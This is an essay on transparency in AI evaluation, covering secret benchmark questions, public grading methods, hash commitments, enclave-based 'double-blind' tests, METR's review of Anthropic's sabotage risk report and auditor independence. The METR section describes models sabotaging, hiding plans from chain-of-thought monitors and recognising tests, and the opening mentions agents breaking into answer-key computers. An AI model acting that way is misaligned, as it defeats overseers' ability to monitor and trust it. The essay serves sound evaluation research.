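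The first test of a commercial model on new questions sends them to the model's developer. New questions also don't stop an agent from searching for related work or breaking into the computer that holds the answer key. Writing them is expensive, and a new set may be easier or harder than the old one, so testers have to run older models on it before they can compare scores over time. New questions also bring new mistakes. Epoch had to correct or remove 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. A tester who replaces a private set every few months may retire the questions before anyone finds the errors in their answer keys.

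## Publishing the method and keeping the questions secret

Leaks are a good reason to hide questions and answer keys, but a lab that hides them can still explain what its test measures and how it marks the answers. Truong and colleagues recommend such a division, which they call private content and public design. The content includes the questions and answer keys, while the design is what the test should measure and the evidence that it measures it. They want testers to publish the whole design and to keep replacing the content, because a hidden question becomes less secret each time somebody sends it to a lab's servers.

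### Five tests compared

Truong and colleagues examine five tests: the SAT, the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Scale AI's SEAL rankings of language models, Chatbot Arena, and HELM, a collection of language-model tests from Stanford University.

| Test | Kept secret | Published | Trust, in the researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Questions in current use | Test specifications, and studies of how well scores predict college grades | Mature and trusted |
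| NIST face recognition | The test photos, often even after the test | Protocols, error measures and detailed reports | High |
| SEAL | Questions and scoring thresholds | Broad subject areas and a general account of the method | Moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | Future prompts, which visitors have yet to write | Past prompts, answers, votes and the rating formula | Medium to high |
| HELM | Some medical questions | Nearly all prompts, answers and scoring code | High |

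The ratings don't come from a survey, and most of the researchers work at Stanford, which runs HELM. Even if the ratings are accurate, they don't show whether secrecy or openness earns more trust. NIST's tests and HELM are both rated "high", although NIST keeps its photos secret and Stanford publishes almost everything. A simpler explanation for both ratings is that neither organization sells the products it tests. A lab that tests its own model lacks that advantage, so it may have to publish more than NIST does to earn the same trust.

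NIST's facial recognition tests are still the best example of hidden material producing informative results. Companies fit their software to a public interface and run it through a validation package before they submit it, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms*. NIST then runs the software on photos that the companies have never seen. NIST's Patrick Grother says in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that this "reduces the opportunities to cheat". In its main tracks, NIST accepts one submission from each participant every four months, so companies can't learn much about the photos through repeated attempts. NIST still publishes details about the results. Its *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a 2019 report on how the accuracy of nearly 200 algorithms varied between demographic groups.

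NIST has two advantages over someone who tests a chatbot. It runs the software on its own computers, so the photos never leave them. It also needs no judgement to mark an answer, because two photos either show the same person or they don't. NIST can therefore describe its grader completely in a short public protocol. A lab that marks medical advice against a rubric would need to publish much more to be as clear.

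SEAL is harder to trust because Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers. Truong and colleagues point out that this data may resemble the test questions, which would favour Scale AI's customers, and outsiders can't check because they don't see the data or the questions.

Truong and colleagues conclude from Chatbot Arena that testers should also hide the formula that turns marks into a score, and even the rules for reporting results, since companies can optimize for both. This is unconvincing because companies gained their advantage there by privately testing many versions and publishing only the best. A company can do that without knowing the formula, and secret reporting rules would make the practice harder for outsiders to notice.

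### Where the grader belongs

The proposal is least clear about answer verification. Truong and colleagues say testers should hide the content, which they define to include the rule for matching a model's answer to the key. But they also list "scoring criteria" and "scoring methods" among the parts of the design that testers should publish. A matching rule is a scoring method, so a lab could cite the paper to support either publishing the rule or hiding it.

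Publishing the method may mean that a lab describes it in general terms and hides the exact rule. That would leave out too much, because mathematics graders that fit the same general description can give very different marks to the same answers.

A lab should decide what to publish by asking what hiding each part would prevent. A program that treats "180 minutes" and "3 hours" as equal doesn't contain the answer to any question, so publishing it can't leak any answers. The risk of gaming is also small for exact-match graders, so the lab can publish the matching rule and hide the answer key. Test code also serves as the answer key, so the lab has to keep the code secret until it retires the task.

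Model graders are harder to classify because their prompts mix general instructions with answers. For example, a lab testing medical advice might ask a model to explain to a patient why antibiotics won't cure a cold. The lab could divide the grader's prompt as follows.

| Part | Example | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | The model's name, version and settings | With the score |
| General instructions | "Give points only for what the answer states, not for what it implies" | With the score |
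| Rules for special cases | A refusal earns nothing, and dangerous advice cancels all points | With the score |
| Output and arithmetic | Points for each criterion, divided by the maximum | With the score |
| Question | The request about antibiotics | After retirement |
| Question-specific rubric | Two points for saying that viruses cause colds, one for mentioning resistance | After retirement |

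As a rule of thumb, the lab can publish every line that stays the same from one question to the next. Some of these lines need more thought because they give away part of every answer. For example, if every question gives a point for advising the patient to see a doctor, publishing that criterion may lead developers to train models to add the advice everywhere, even where it is useless. The lab could hide the criterion, or publish it and take off points for needless referrals.

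Outsiders can use the public half of the prompt to test the grader. They can write their own medical questions and rubrics, submit deliberately wrong answers, and count how many the grader accepts. Someone who wants to cheat can run the same experiment, so the lab should run it first and fix the weaknesses it finds. However, nobody can use this experiment to check the secret rubrics. If the rubric for the antibiotics question wrongly gave a point for recommending antibiotics, outsiders could not tell.

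The Canadian AI Safety Institute makes a similar distinction in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED). It asks testers to report a model grader's prompt and version, or the rubric they gave to human graders, but to withhold test questions that could end up in training data. The guidance doesn't explain what to do when the rubric contains the answers, but a lab could follow both requests by splitting the prompt and withholding the part with the answers.

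### Letting outsiders see some of the questions

A lab can show readers what its questions are like without publishing the whole test. The easiest way is to publish a few samples. The lab could pick flattering ones, so McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM checklist gives full credit only if the lab states whether its example is representative in difficulty and relevance. Choosing samples at random would be more convincing than the lab's own assurance that they are representative.

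A lab can also divide the test at random into a public part and a held-out part. Developers can use the public questions to find faults in their models. A much higher score on the public questions than on the held-out ones is a sign of contamination. ISED recommends this comparison but warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar training material, so testers may have to hold back a large share of the test.

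The grader's error rates are even safer to publish. Readers can use the rates of false acceptance and false rejection on the secret questions to correct the reported score without learning anything about any question.

Finally, the lab can publish everything once it no longer needs the questions. Mathematicians have tried two versions of this in a project called First Proof. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten research questions that they had solved but never posted online. They posted the answers in encrypted form and made them readable about a week later, on February 13. Anyone could try the questions in the meantime, but they didn't formally grade the attempts and couldn't verify how much human help a model had received.

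For the next round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the project kept the problems secret and ran the tests itself. It announced the round in March, ran four AI systems between May 28 and June 1, and had 30 mathematicians referee the results. At least two referees marked each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced it. At least one system got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. On June 10, the project released its report with the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs, so readers who doubt a grade can read the proof and the referees' reports on it.

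This schedule also limited the damage from questions passing through companies' servers. Before the test, Abouzaid and colleagues checked the difficulty of their problems only on models whose providers agreed to retain no data, which ruled out OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. During the test, they could send the problems to the companies with less worry because they were about to publish them anyway. However, they can't use the problems again, and 30 referees is a lot of expert labour for ten questions. A lab with thousands of questions would probably retire a fraction of them at a time.

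### Fixing a procedure in advance

When a lab publishes its rubric months after the score, readers may wonder whether it is the rubric the lab actually used. Suppose a model scores 71%, and the lab then drops two criteria and reports 76%. It could later publish the shorter rubric as if it had been using it all along. A cryptographic commitment makes this kind of change detectable. It works as follows:

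1. The lab puts the procedure into a file, $m$, which contains the questions, keys, rubrics, grader's prompt and scoring formula.
2. It generates a long random string, $r$, and attaches it to the file.
3. It applies a public hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. If the lab changed one comma in the file, the code would be completely different.
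4. It publishes the code before the test, somewhere with a date that it can't alter.
5. It runs the test and reports the score.
6. After it retires the questions, it publishes $m$ and $r$. Anyone can apply the same function to them and compare the result with the earlier code.

As *IMMACULATE* (2026) writes it, the code is

$$c = \operatorname{Hash}(m \,\|\, r),$$

where the two bars mean that one text follows the other. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties that make this useful. The code is "binding" because nobody can feasibly find a different file that produces the same code. It is "hiding" because it reveals nothing about the file. The random string is there for the second property. If the lab hashed only the answer "3 hours", anyone could hash "1 hour", "2 hours" and "3 hours" until one of the codes matched.

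A matching code proves that the file is the same, but not that the procedure was good or that the lab followed it. To check that the lab followed it, outsiders also need the transcripts to regrade some answers. A lab could also commit to ten different rubrics and later reveal only the one that gave the best score. To rule this out, the lab should number its commitments in a public list and eventually reveal all of them.

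*Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) describes PeerBench, a testing scheme built around commitments. In each round, independent testers write private questions and scoring functions and publish hashes of them. They then run the models and publish hashes of the answers. A public source of random numbers selects some of the questions, which the testers must reveal so that others can check the hashes and rerun the tests. At the end of the round, which might last a month, the testers publish everything and retire the questions.

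The random selection stops a tester from revealing only the best questions. A lab could adopt it without the rest of the scheme, in which testers also lose deposits for misconduct and have reputation scores that affect how much their questions count. PeerBench is a prototype, and Cheng and colleagues leave some of it to future work, including a scoring system that resists collusion.

### Dangerous subjects

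The case for secrecy is different for questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A correct answer about making a pathogen more dangerous can still help someone do harm years later, whereas a retired mathematics question is harmless. People in the field call this an information hazard. They call it an attention hazard when publication draws malicious people to an idea they might not have considered.

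In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) argue that information hazards are unlikely to explain everything that labs leave out. Their main example is a trial for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which measured how much the model helped people plan to acquire bioweapons. Anthropic compared the participants' scores with a baseline of 25% for people who had only the internet, and one of its thresholds for significant additional risk was five times the baseline. Five times 25% is 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores. The rubric might help someone build a weapon, but it is hard to see how the range could.

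Ho and Berg accept that some of the secrecy is justified, and they think Anthropic was largely right to apply stricter safeguards to the model. But they object that readers have to take the labs' word for what the tests show, even though a lab may have an incentive to test or report too little.

The labs had set out their reasons for secrecy three months earlier, in Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It sorts information into three tiers:

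- The public should get the research question, a general description of the method, the main results and their limitations. For a benchmark, labs should also publish one example question, with any dangerous details removed.
- Trusted experts, governments and other developers should get the detailed methods and interpretation.
- Private datasets and specific weaknesses of a model should stay with the few parties who need them. A lab may share a weakness more widely after repairing it or after a set time, such as 12 months.

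Under these tiers, Anthropic was justified in withholding the rubric but should have published the range of scores. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants public reports to explain how a lab calculated its results in enough detail for readers to assess them critically, except where the details would reveal capabilities that someone could misuse.

The Forum also reports that some experts think labs should disclose more when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This is sensible, because such a claim usually rests on a low score, and a grader that rejects right answers will make a dangerous model look safe. Readers therefore most need to know how often the grader rejects right answers. Disclosing the details is also less hazardous if the model really can't do the task.

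McCaslin and colleagues show how much a lab can reveal about a dangerous question. Their made-up example asks for a way to modify a pathogen. They black out the pathogen, the trait and the laboratory steps, but leave the four things an answer must contain and the approximate length of some of the removed passages. They add that the question is harder than 54% of the test and typical in its level of detail. Readers can tell that the test requires a detailed plan rather than a single fact, which they couldn't determine for Anthropic's 33 private questions on bioweapons. A lab that can't safely publish even this much loses no marks under STREAM if an independent party, such as a government AI institute, receives the details and confirms receipt in a statement.

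ISED makes openness the default and calls the exceptions "selective disclosure". It says testers should withhold dangerous datasets, methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and questions that might leak into training data. When they withhold a dangerous dataset, they should explain how they created and validated it and perhaps add invented examples. Like the Forum, the institute distinguishes the public from trusted bodies such as governments, and from developers, who may need to know exactly how their model failed.

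Another approach is to publish the questions but only hashes of the answers. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes that experts write questions and hash each answer together with its question, so that nobody can prepare a table of hashes in advance. An organizer passes the questions to other experts, who answer them and return their own hashes. The organizer keeps the questions on which the hashes agree, without seeing any answers. A developer can then hash a model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash.

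This procedure works only for short answers with one standard form, since "180 minutes" and "3 hours" produce unrelated codes. Attackers could also find answers by guessing, so Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function that takes an ordinary processor core about a minute per guess. If the answer is one of 10,000 known chemicals, trying them all would take one core about a week, but a hundred cores could do it in under two hours. Using a model to rank the chemicals so that the most likely are tried first would shorten the search further. The questions are also public, so they could draw attention to an important step in making a weapon.

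### Hidden mistakes and vague descriptions

Outsiders cannot check private questions for errors. This is a serious objection, because SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both turned out to contain many errors even though experts had vetted them. Cheng and colleagues add that the owner of a private benchmark has sole control over the questions and the scoring.

A random release reduces this problem. Suppose a lab has 200 private questions and publishes 20 of them, chosen at random, with their answer keys and rubrics. If outsiders find five faulty ones, the lab should expect about 50 among all 200 and has good reason to stop relying on the score. If they find none, the test is probably not terrible, but it may still have many errors. If 26 of the 200 questions (13%) were faulty, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Larger or repeated releases give a better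 estimate, but the lab has to replace the questions it publishes.

A lab can also publish a design that is too vague to be useful. For example, nobody could mark an answer using only the statement "Experts developed a rigorous rubric." Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark is already poorly documented. Even a careful description leaves room for doubt. First Proof had four grades, from "essentially flawless" to rejection, and some of its expert referees still had to ask about the boundaries between grades.

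A lab could test its description of the grading method by having people who have never worked on the benchmark use it to grade a model's answers to retired questions. If their marks are nearly the same as those of the lab's grader, the description is specific enough. Otherwise, the lab has left out something that affects the score.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject any compromise between openness and secrecy. Supporters of full openness argue that every hidden part favours insiders and that testers should deal with contamination by adding new questions. Their case is good for mathematics and programming, where new problems are fairly easy to find, but much weaker for bioweapons, where writing new questions doesn't remove the danger. Supporters of full secrecy consider an uncontaminated score more important than a reproducible one, and would hide the rubrics too. But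 a lab can keep its questions out of training data without hiding its general grading instructions, and readers need those instructions to understand what the uncontaminated score measures.

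## Confidential checks by outside evaluators

Readers can't find mistakes in a rubric that a lab keeps secret, but the lab can let a trusted outsider look for them. The outsider inspects the lab's procedure, or runs a separate test with its own questions and grader, and publishes its conclusions. Financial audits work similarly, since shareholders read the auditor's opinion without seeing the company's invoices.

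Confidential checks avoid most of the risks of publication because only a few people see the material. But readers have to trust that the evaluator is competent and independent, often without enough information to judge either.

### The double-blind pilot

An outside evaluator who tests a commercial model normally sends the questions to the developer's servers, where they may end up in training data. The developer could instead hand over the model's weights, the numbers that would let anyone run a copy, but these are among its most valuable secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that put the model and the questions on a computer meant to hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

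Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies, ran the test and graded the responses. In a second test, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, another nonprofit, provided the software, and Google Cloud provided the computer.

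The computer was a secure enclave. Its chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that even the company operating the machine can't read. The enclave also produces a signed hash of its software. Each side can compare this hash with the one it expects before it sends anything, a check known as attestation. The full design has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and its own code.
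2. One of them starts the enclave. This gives it only one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
3. Both ask for the signed hash and check it.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the parties can exchange mock versions of the model and the benchmark to practise on.
5. Both upload their code and secret material.
6. Each reviews the other's code. A party can black out trade secrets, but a program checks that the hidden lines use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave.
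7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever party they have chosen.

The sixth step is possible because even secret code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers. An evaluator can therefore know, without learning what a hidden passage computes, that it has no way to copy the prompts elsewhere.

AVERI never saw the model's weights, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public learned how the test worked, but nobody published a safety score.

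### What the hardware can guarantee

The pilot did not fully implement the design. Google would have had to rebuild the model's software from open-source parts to make all of it checkable, and the team considered this too much work. AVERI therefore accepted some code that it could neither read nor check against the list of approved operations. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because the process uses private signing keys.

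Another weakness is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave should protect its users unless the company operating the computer conspires with the chip's manufacturer. In the pilot, Google operated the computer and also owned the model, so it was the party AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from. AVERI still had to trust Google, though less than if it had sent the prompts to Google's ordinary servers. An evaluator could reduce this problem by using another company's cloud, if the developer were willing to send its weights there.

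Enclaves can also have security flaws. WhatsApp uses one to summarize private messages with AI, and *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes 28 issues the company found in that system. Attackers could have used eight of them to bypass its privacy guarantees. The pilot used a different system, so these figures don't estimate its flaws, but they are a reason to have outsiders inspect any enclave before relying on it.

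Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing earlier measurements by NVIDIA, which makes the chip. They found legal agreements and code review to be the larger burden. The pilot used a single chip and a small model that was already a year old. This was real progress over a 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which had used only GPT-2, an obsolete public model, and five rows of a public dataset. But the largest models need many connected chips, and the team has not yet tested such a setup.

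The name "double-blind" is misleading, and "mutually confidential" would describe the pilot better. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug, but AVERI's staff knew whose model they were grading. First Proof's second round was closer to the medical meaning, because the mathematicians who refereed it did not know which AI system had written each solution.

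Keeping the questions secret doesn't show that the grading is valid. Suppose a model gives 400 responses, 20 of them dangerous, and the graders recognize only 12. They will report a rate of 3% instead of 5%, and every hash will still match. Neither the developer nor the public can catch the mistake without seeing the responses. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, raises the questions of what a developer actually tested and what evidence connects the test to the claim. An enclave can help establish which questions a model answered, but not whether the answers support a claim about safety.

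Without revealing any prompts, AVERI could have reported how many responses its staff graded, how many people graded each one, and how often they agreed. Trask and colleagues say only that MLCommons working groups, which included AVERI representatives, wrote the criteria for a violation. Taking part probably helped AVERI apply the criteria correctly, but it may also have made AVERI slower to notice any flaws in them.

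### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outsiders can also examine a lab's internal evidence without running a new test. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means that the models act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but disputes some of the reasoning. It also explains how METR carried out the review.

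Anthropic gave METR the report with and without redactions, and a draft critique by one of its own teams. It also shared samples of data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence for its earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny.

Several of these assumptions concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If training penalizes a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it, and people who read its reasoning will be falsely reassured. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its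 report.

Ordinary readers would probably not have found this mistake, and publishing a grader's code would not have helped. The evidence was inside Anthropic, which looked for it only because METR asked a specific question that the company had agreed to answer.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about reasoning that the model does not write down. It thought Opus 4 could pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, or recognize that it was in a test, without showing it in its chain of thought. Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour would then be less reliable than the company claimed. METR also thought Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage. An earlier version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed many of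 METR's points.

The review also covered monitors, a kind of grader that looks for misbehaviour in what a model writes and does. Anthropic's case relied partly on them. METR asked how Anthropic had checked their accuracy, and Anthropic supplied evidence. METR did not publish an error rate, so readers don't know how often the monitors were wrong. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on known cases of misbehaviour, which would show how often they miss it.

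METR published its checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers. METR wanted to verify the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's answers, but this is weak evidence because one employee knows only part of what a company does.

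Anthropic also asked METR to comment on the redactions, which METR found small, clearly marked and justified on balance. Two of the redacted details mattered to METR's conclusions: estimates of how much more computing had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR had to trust Anthropic's computing estimates because it could not verify them directly, and readers, who cannot see the estimates, have to trust METR's account of them.

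### When access produces little evidence

In September 2026, several AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with much of the access that employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough. It gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually get to test a model. (Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it is preparing to work as an embedded evaluator.)

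Outside evaluators embedded in labs could also examine graders that labs are unlikely to publish. MINT Research reports that Apollo has proposed letting outsiders examine the tasks and reward models used in training. Anthropic already checks its own training tasks, but it has acknowledged that it has not measured how well the check works and that it found some faulty tasks only after training on them. An outsider could estimate how many faulty tasks Anthropic missed by examining a random sample of the tasks.

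Giving evaluators access to a company doesn't guarantee useful findings, an objection that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes in its title. An evaluator may work inside the company and still not be allowed to investigate the most important question. For example, the scope that METR agreed with OpenAI for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, so METR could not answer the question that Apollo considers essential.

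Cotra (2026) goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that verification is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure this risk, and companies' claims about it are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. Cotra concludes that the field needs more evidence before it can agree on standards, and that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra works at METR and helped write its report on the attack, but makes this argument in a personal capacity.

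Cotra thinks the evidence should be public for three reasons. AI companies learn about each other's methods mainly from public documents, since sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Publication also lets scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid development, join the discussion. Finally, readers can tell which evaluators do good work, so a company gains less by hiring a friendly one.

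This argument is stronger when answers are checked against a key than when experts judge them. If a lab reports 78% on a multiple-choice test, an auditor with the answer key can confirm the number, and few readers will need to see the questions. If the lab reports that experts found no serious help for bioweapon makers in a model's answers, the standard they applied matters more than how many answers they read. An auditor who agrees with them adds a second opinion, but readers still don't know what the experts counted as "serious help".

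Even METR doesn't fully meet Cotra's standard. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, it described its method in an appendix but published neither its code nor the prompts for the AI agents that read the transcripts. Those prompts served much the same purpose as a model grader's prompt, and without them outsiders can't test whether they led the agents to misread certain kinds of behaviour. Cotra acknowledges the omission and attributes such gaps to limited time and the need to protect companies' secrets.

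### The US government's secret framework

The US government has been much more secretive. In August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not release its updated framework for testing frontier models. According to a commentary by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the tests use, who the "trusted partners" are, or how the government makes decisions.

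Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the government's documents on the framework and sued to get them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the government produced 132 pages with almost everything redacted. The pages show that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, took part in the discussions. Marcus describes the framework as a way to decide which models companies can release, while Cato says it is officially voluntary. With so little text available, outsiders can't tell how much choice a company has in practice.

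Cato argues that the secrecy defeats the framework's purpose, which is to give people who weren't involved a reason to trust a model. Critics may suspect favouritism or an overlooked flaw if the government approves a model, and a political motive if it rejects one. Cato accepts that the government should hide details that would help with a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model.

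METR's review gave readers a conclusion, a list of disagreements and an account of what METR could not check. Readers get nothing comparable under the White House framework, so they learn little from a government approval except that the model met an unknown standard. The tests themselves may still be excellent, since government evaluators may have access to classified information about threats, and secrecy may make companies more willing to show them unreleased models.

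### Who pays, and who may speak

An evaluator that depends on a lab for money may hesitate to criticize it. Miles Brundage, who heads AVERI, says AVERI took no payment for the Google pilot. AVERI accepts no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but several of the companies, including Google DeepMind, let it use their models for free. Google was also an early funder of OpenMined, and half of the 30 people who wrote the technical report list it as an employer. The report nevertheless discloses the pilot's weaknesses, including its reliance on trust in Google.

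Free audits will be harder to sustain once audits become compulsory. From 2028, an Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. If developers choose their own auditors, lenient ones may win the most business. According to MINT Research, Brundage has suggested that the industry could instead pay into a common fund, or that each company could pay for its audit without choosing the auditor.

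AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out other safeguards. It says evaluators should have full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings. AI companies should not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them. Each company should work with several evaluators and let them publish their methods, the access they received, and their disagreements.

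Critics doubt that such rules go far enough. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examines a longer standard from the same forum and finds that its employment check misses past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may also soften a report because it wants the company to invite it back. Disclosure forms cannot remove that incentive, but companies would find it harder to punish criticism if the law required them to admit evaluators.

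*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that other critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Critics could therefore suspect an evaluator of being both too kind to the industry and too alarmed about its products. Publishing the evidence would help against both accusations, because readers could judge the findings without first deciding whose motives to trust.

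The lab also decides how much access evaluators get. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and accepts that OpenAI may have met its separate commitments under the White House Accord, but the pilot still falls short of what Altman promised.

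Evaluators also depend on employees being free to talk to them. During its review of Anthropic's report, METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about it. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. The lack of such reports is reassuring only if employees feel safe to speak up.

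Suppose a lab dismissed an employee for telling an evaluator about a faulty grader, and said the employee had broken its rules on confidential information. A company does need to protect some information, even from an evaluator, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the dismissal was fair without seeing the messages and the rules. But other employees might become more cautious, and the evaluator would then hear only what managers had approved. A written agreement about what staff may tell evaluators, published in advance, would protect the company's secrets and the people who answer questions.

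### One auditor or many readers

Suppose an auditor has a 50% chance of noticing a particular error, while an ordinary reader has only a 10% chance. If $n$ readers look independently, and each has a chance $q$ of noticing the error, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ = 10% and $n$ = 20, the chance that at least one reader finds the error is about 88%, so twenty ordinary readers do better than the auditor. With only two readers, it is 19%. Publication therefore helps most when many people look, and that took a long time for SWE-bench Verified. The formula overstates the benefit if all the readers have the same blind spot. If the evidence is only in the lab's private records, $q$ is zero and no reader will find the error.

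The table applies this reasoning to several kinds of error.

| Error | One auditor with private access | Many public readers |
|---|---|---|
| The lab ran a test many times and reported the best result | Can find it in the lab's records | Usually can't see it |
| A statement about training is wrong | Can question staff and ask for evidence, as METR did | Can rarely check it |
| A few answer keys in specialized subjects are wrong | Needs an expert in each subject | Good chance, if the keys are public and experts read them |
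| A test rejects unusual but correct solutions | Can find many, but may miss unfamiliar approaches | Good chance, especially if they can run the grader |
| The auditor's own standard is poor | Unlikely to notice | Can notice only if the auditor publishes its standard and evidence |

An auditor's conclusion would be more useful if it came with numbers. For example, an auditor could regrade a random sample of a lab's secret answers and publish how often the lab's grader accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones. Readers could then correct the lab's score. Neither the Google pilot nor METR's review of Anthropic produced such figures for the public, although publishing them would not have required revealing any prompts.
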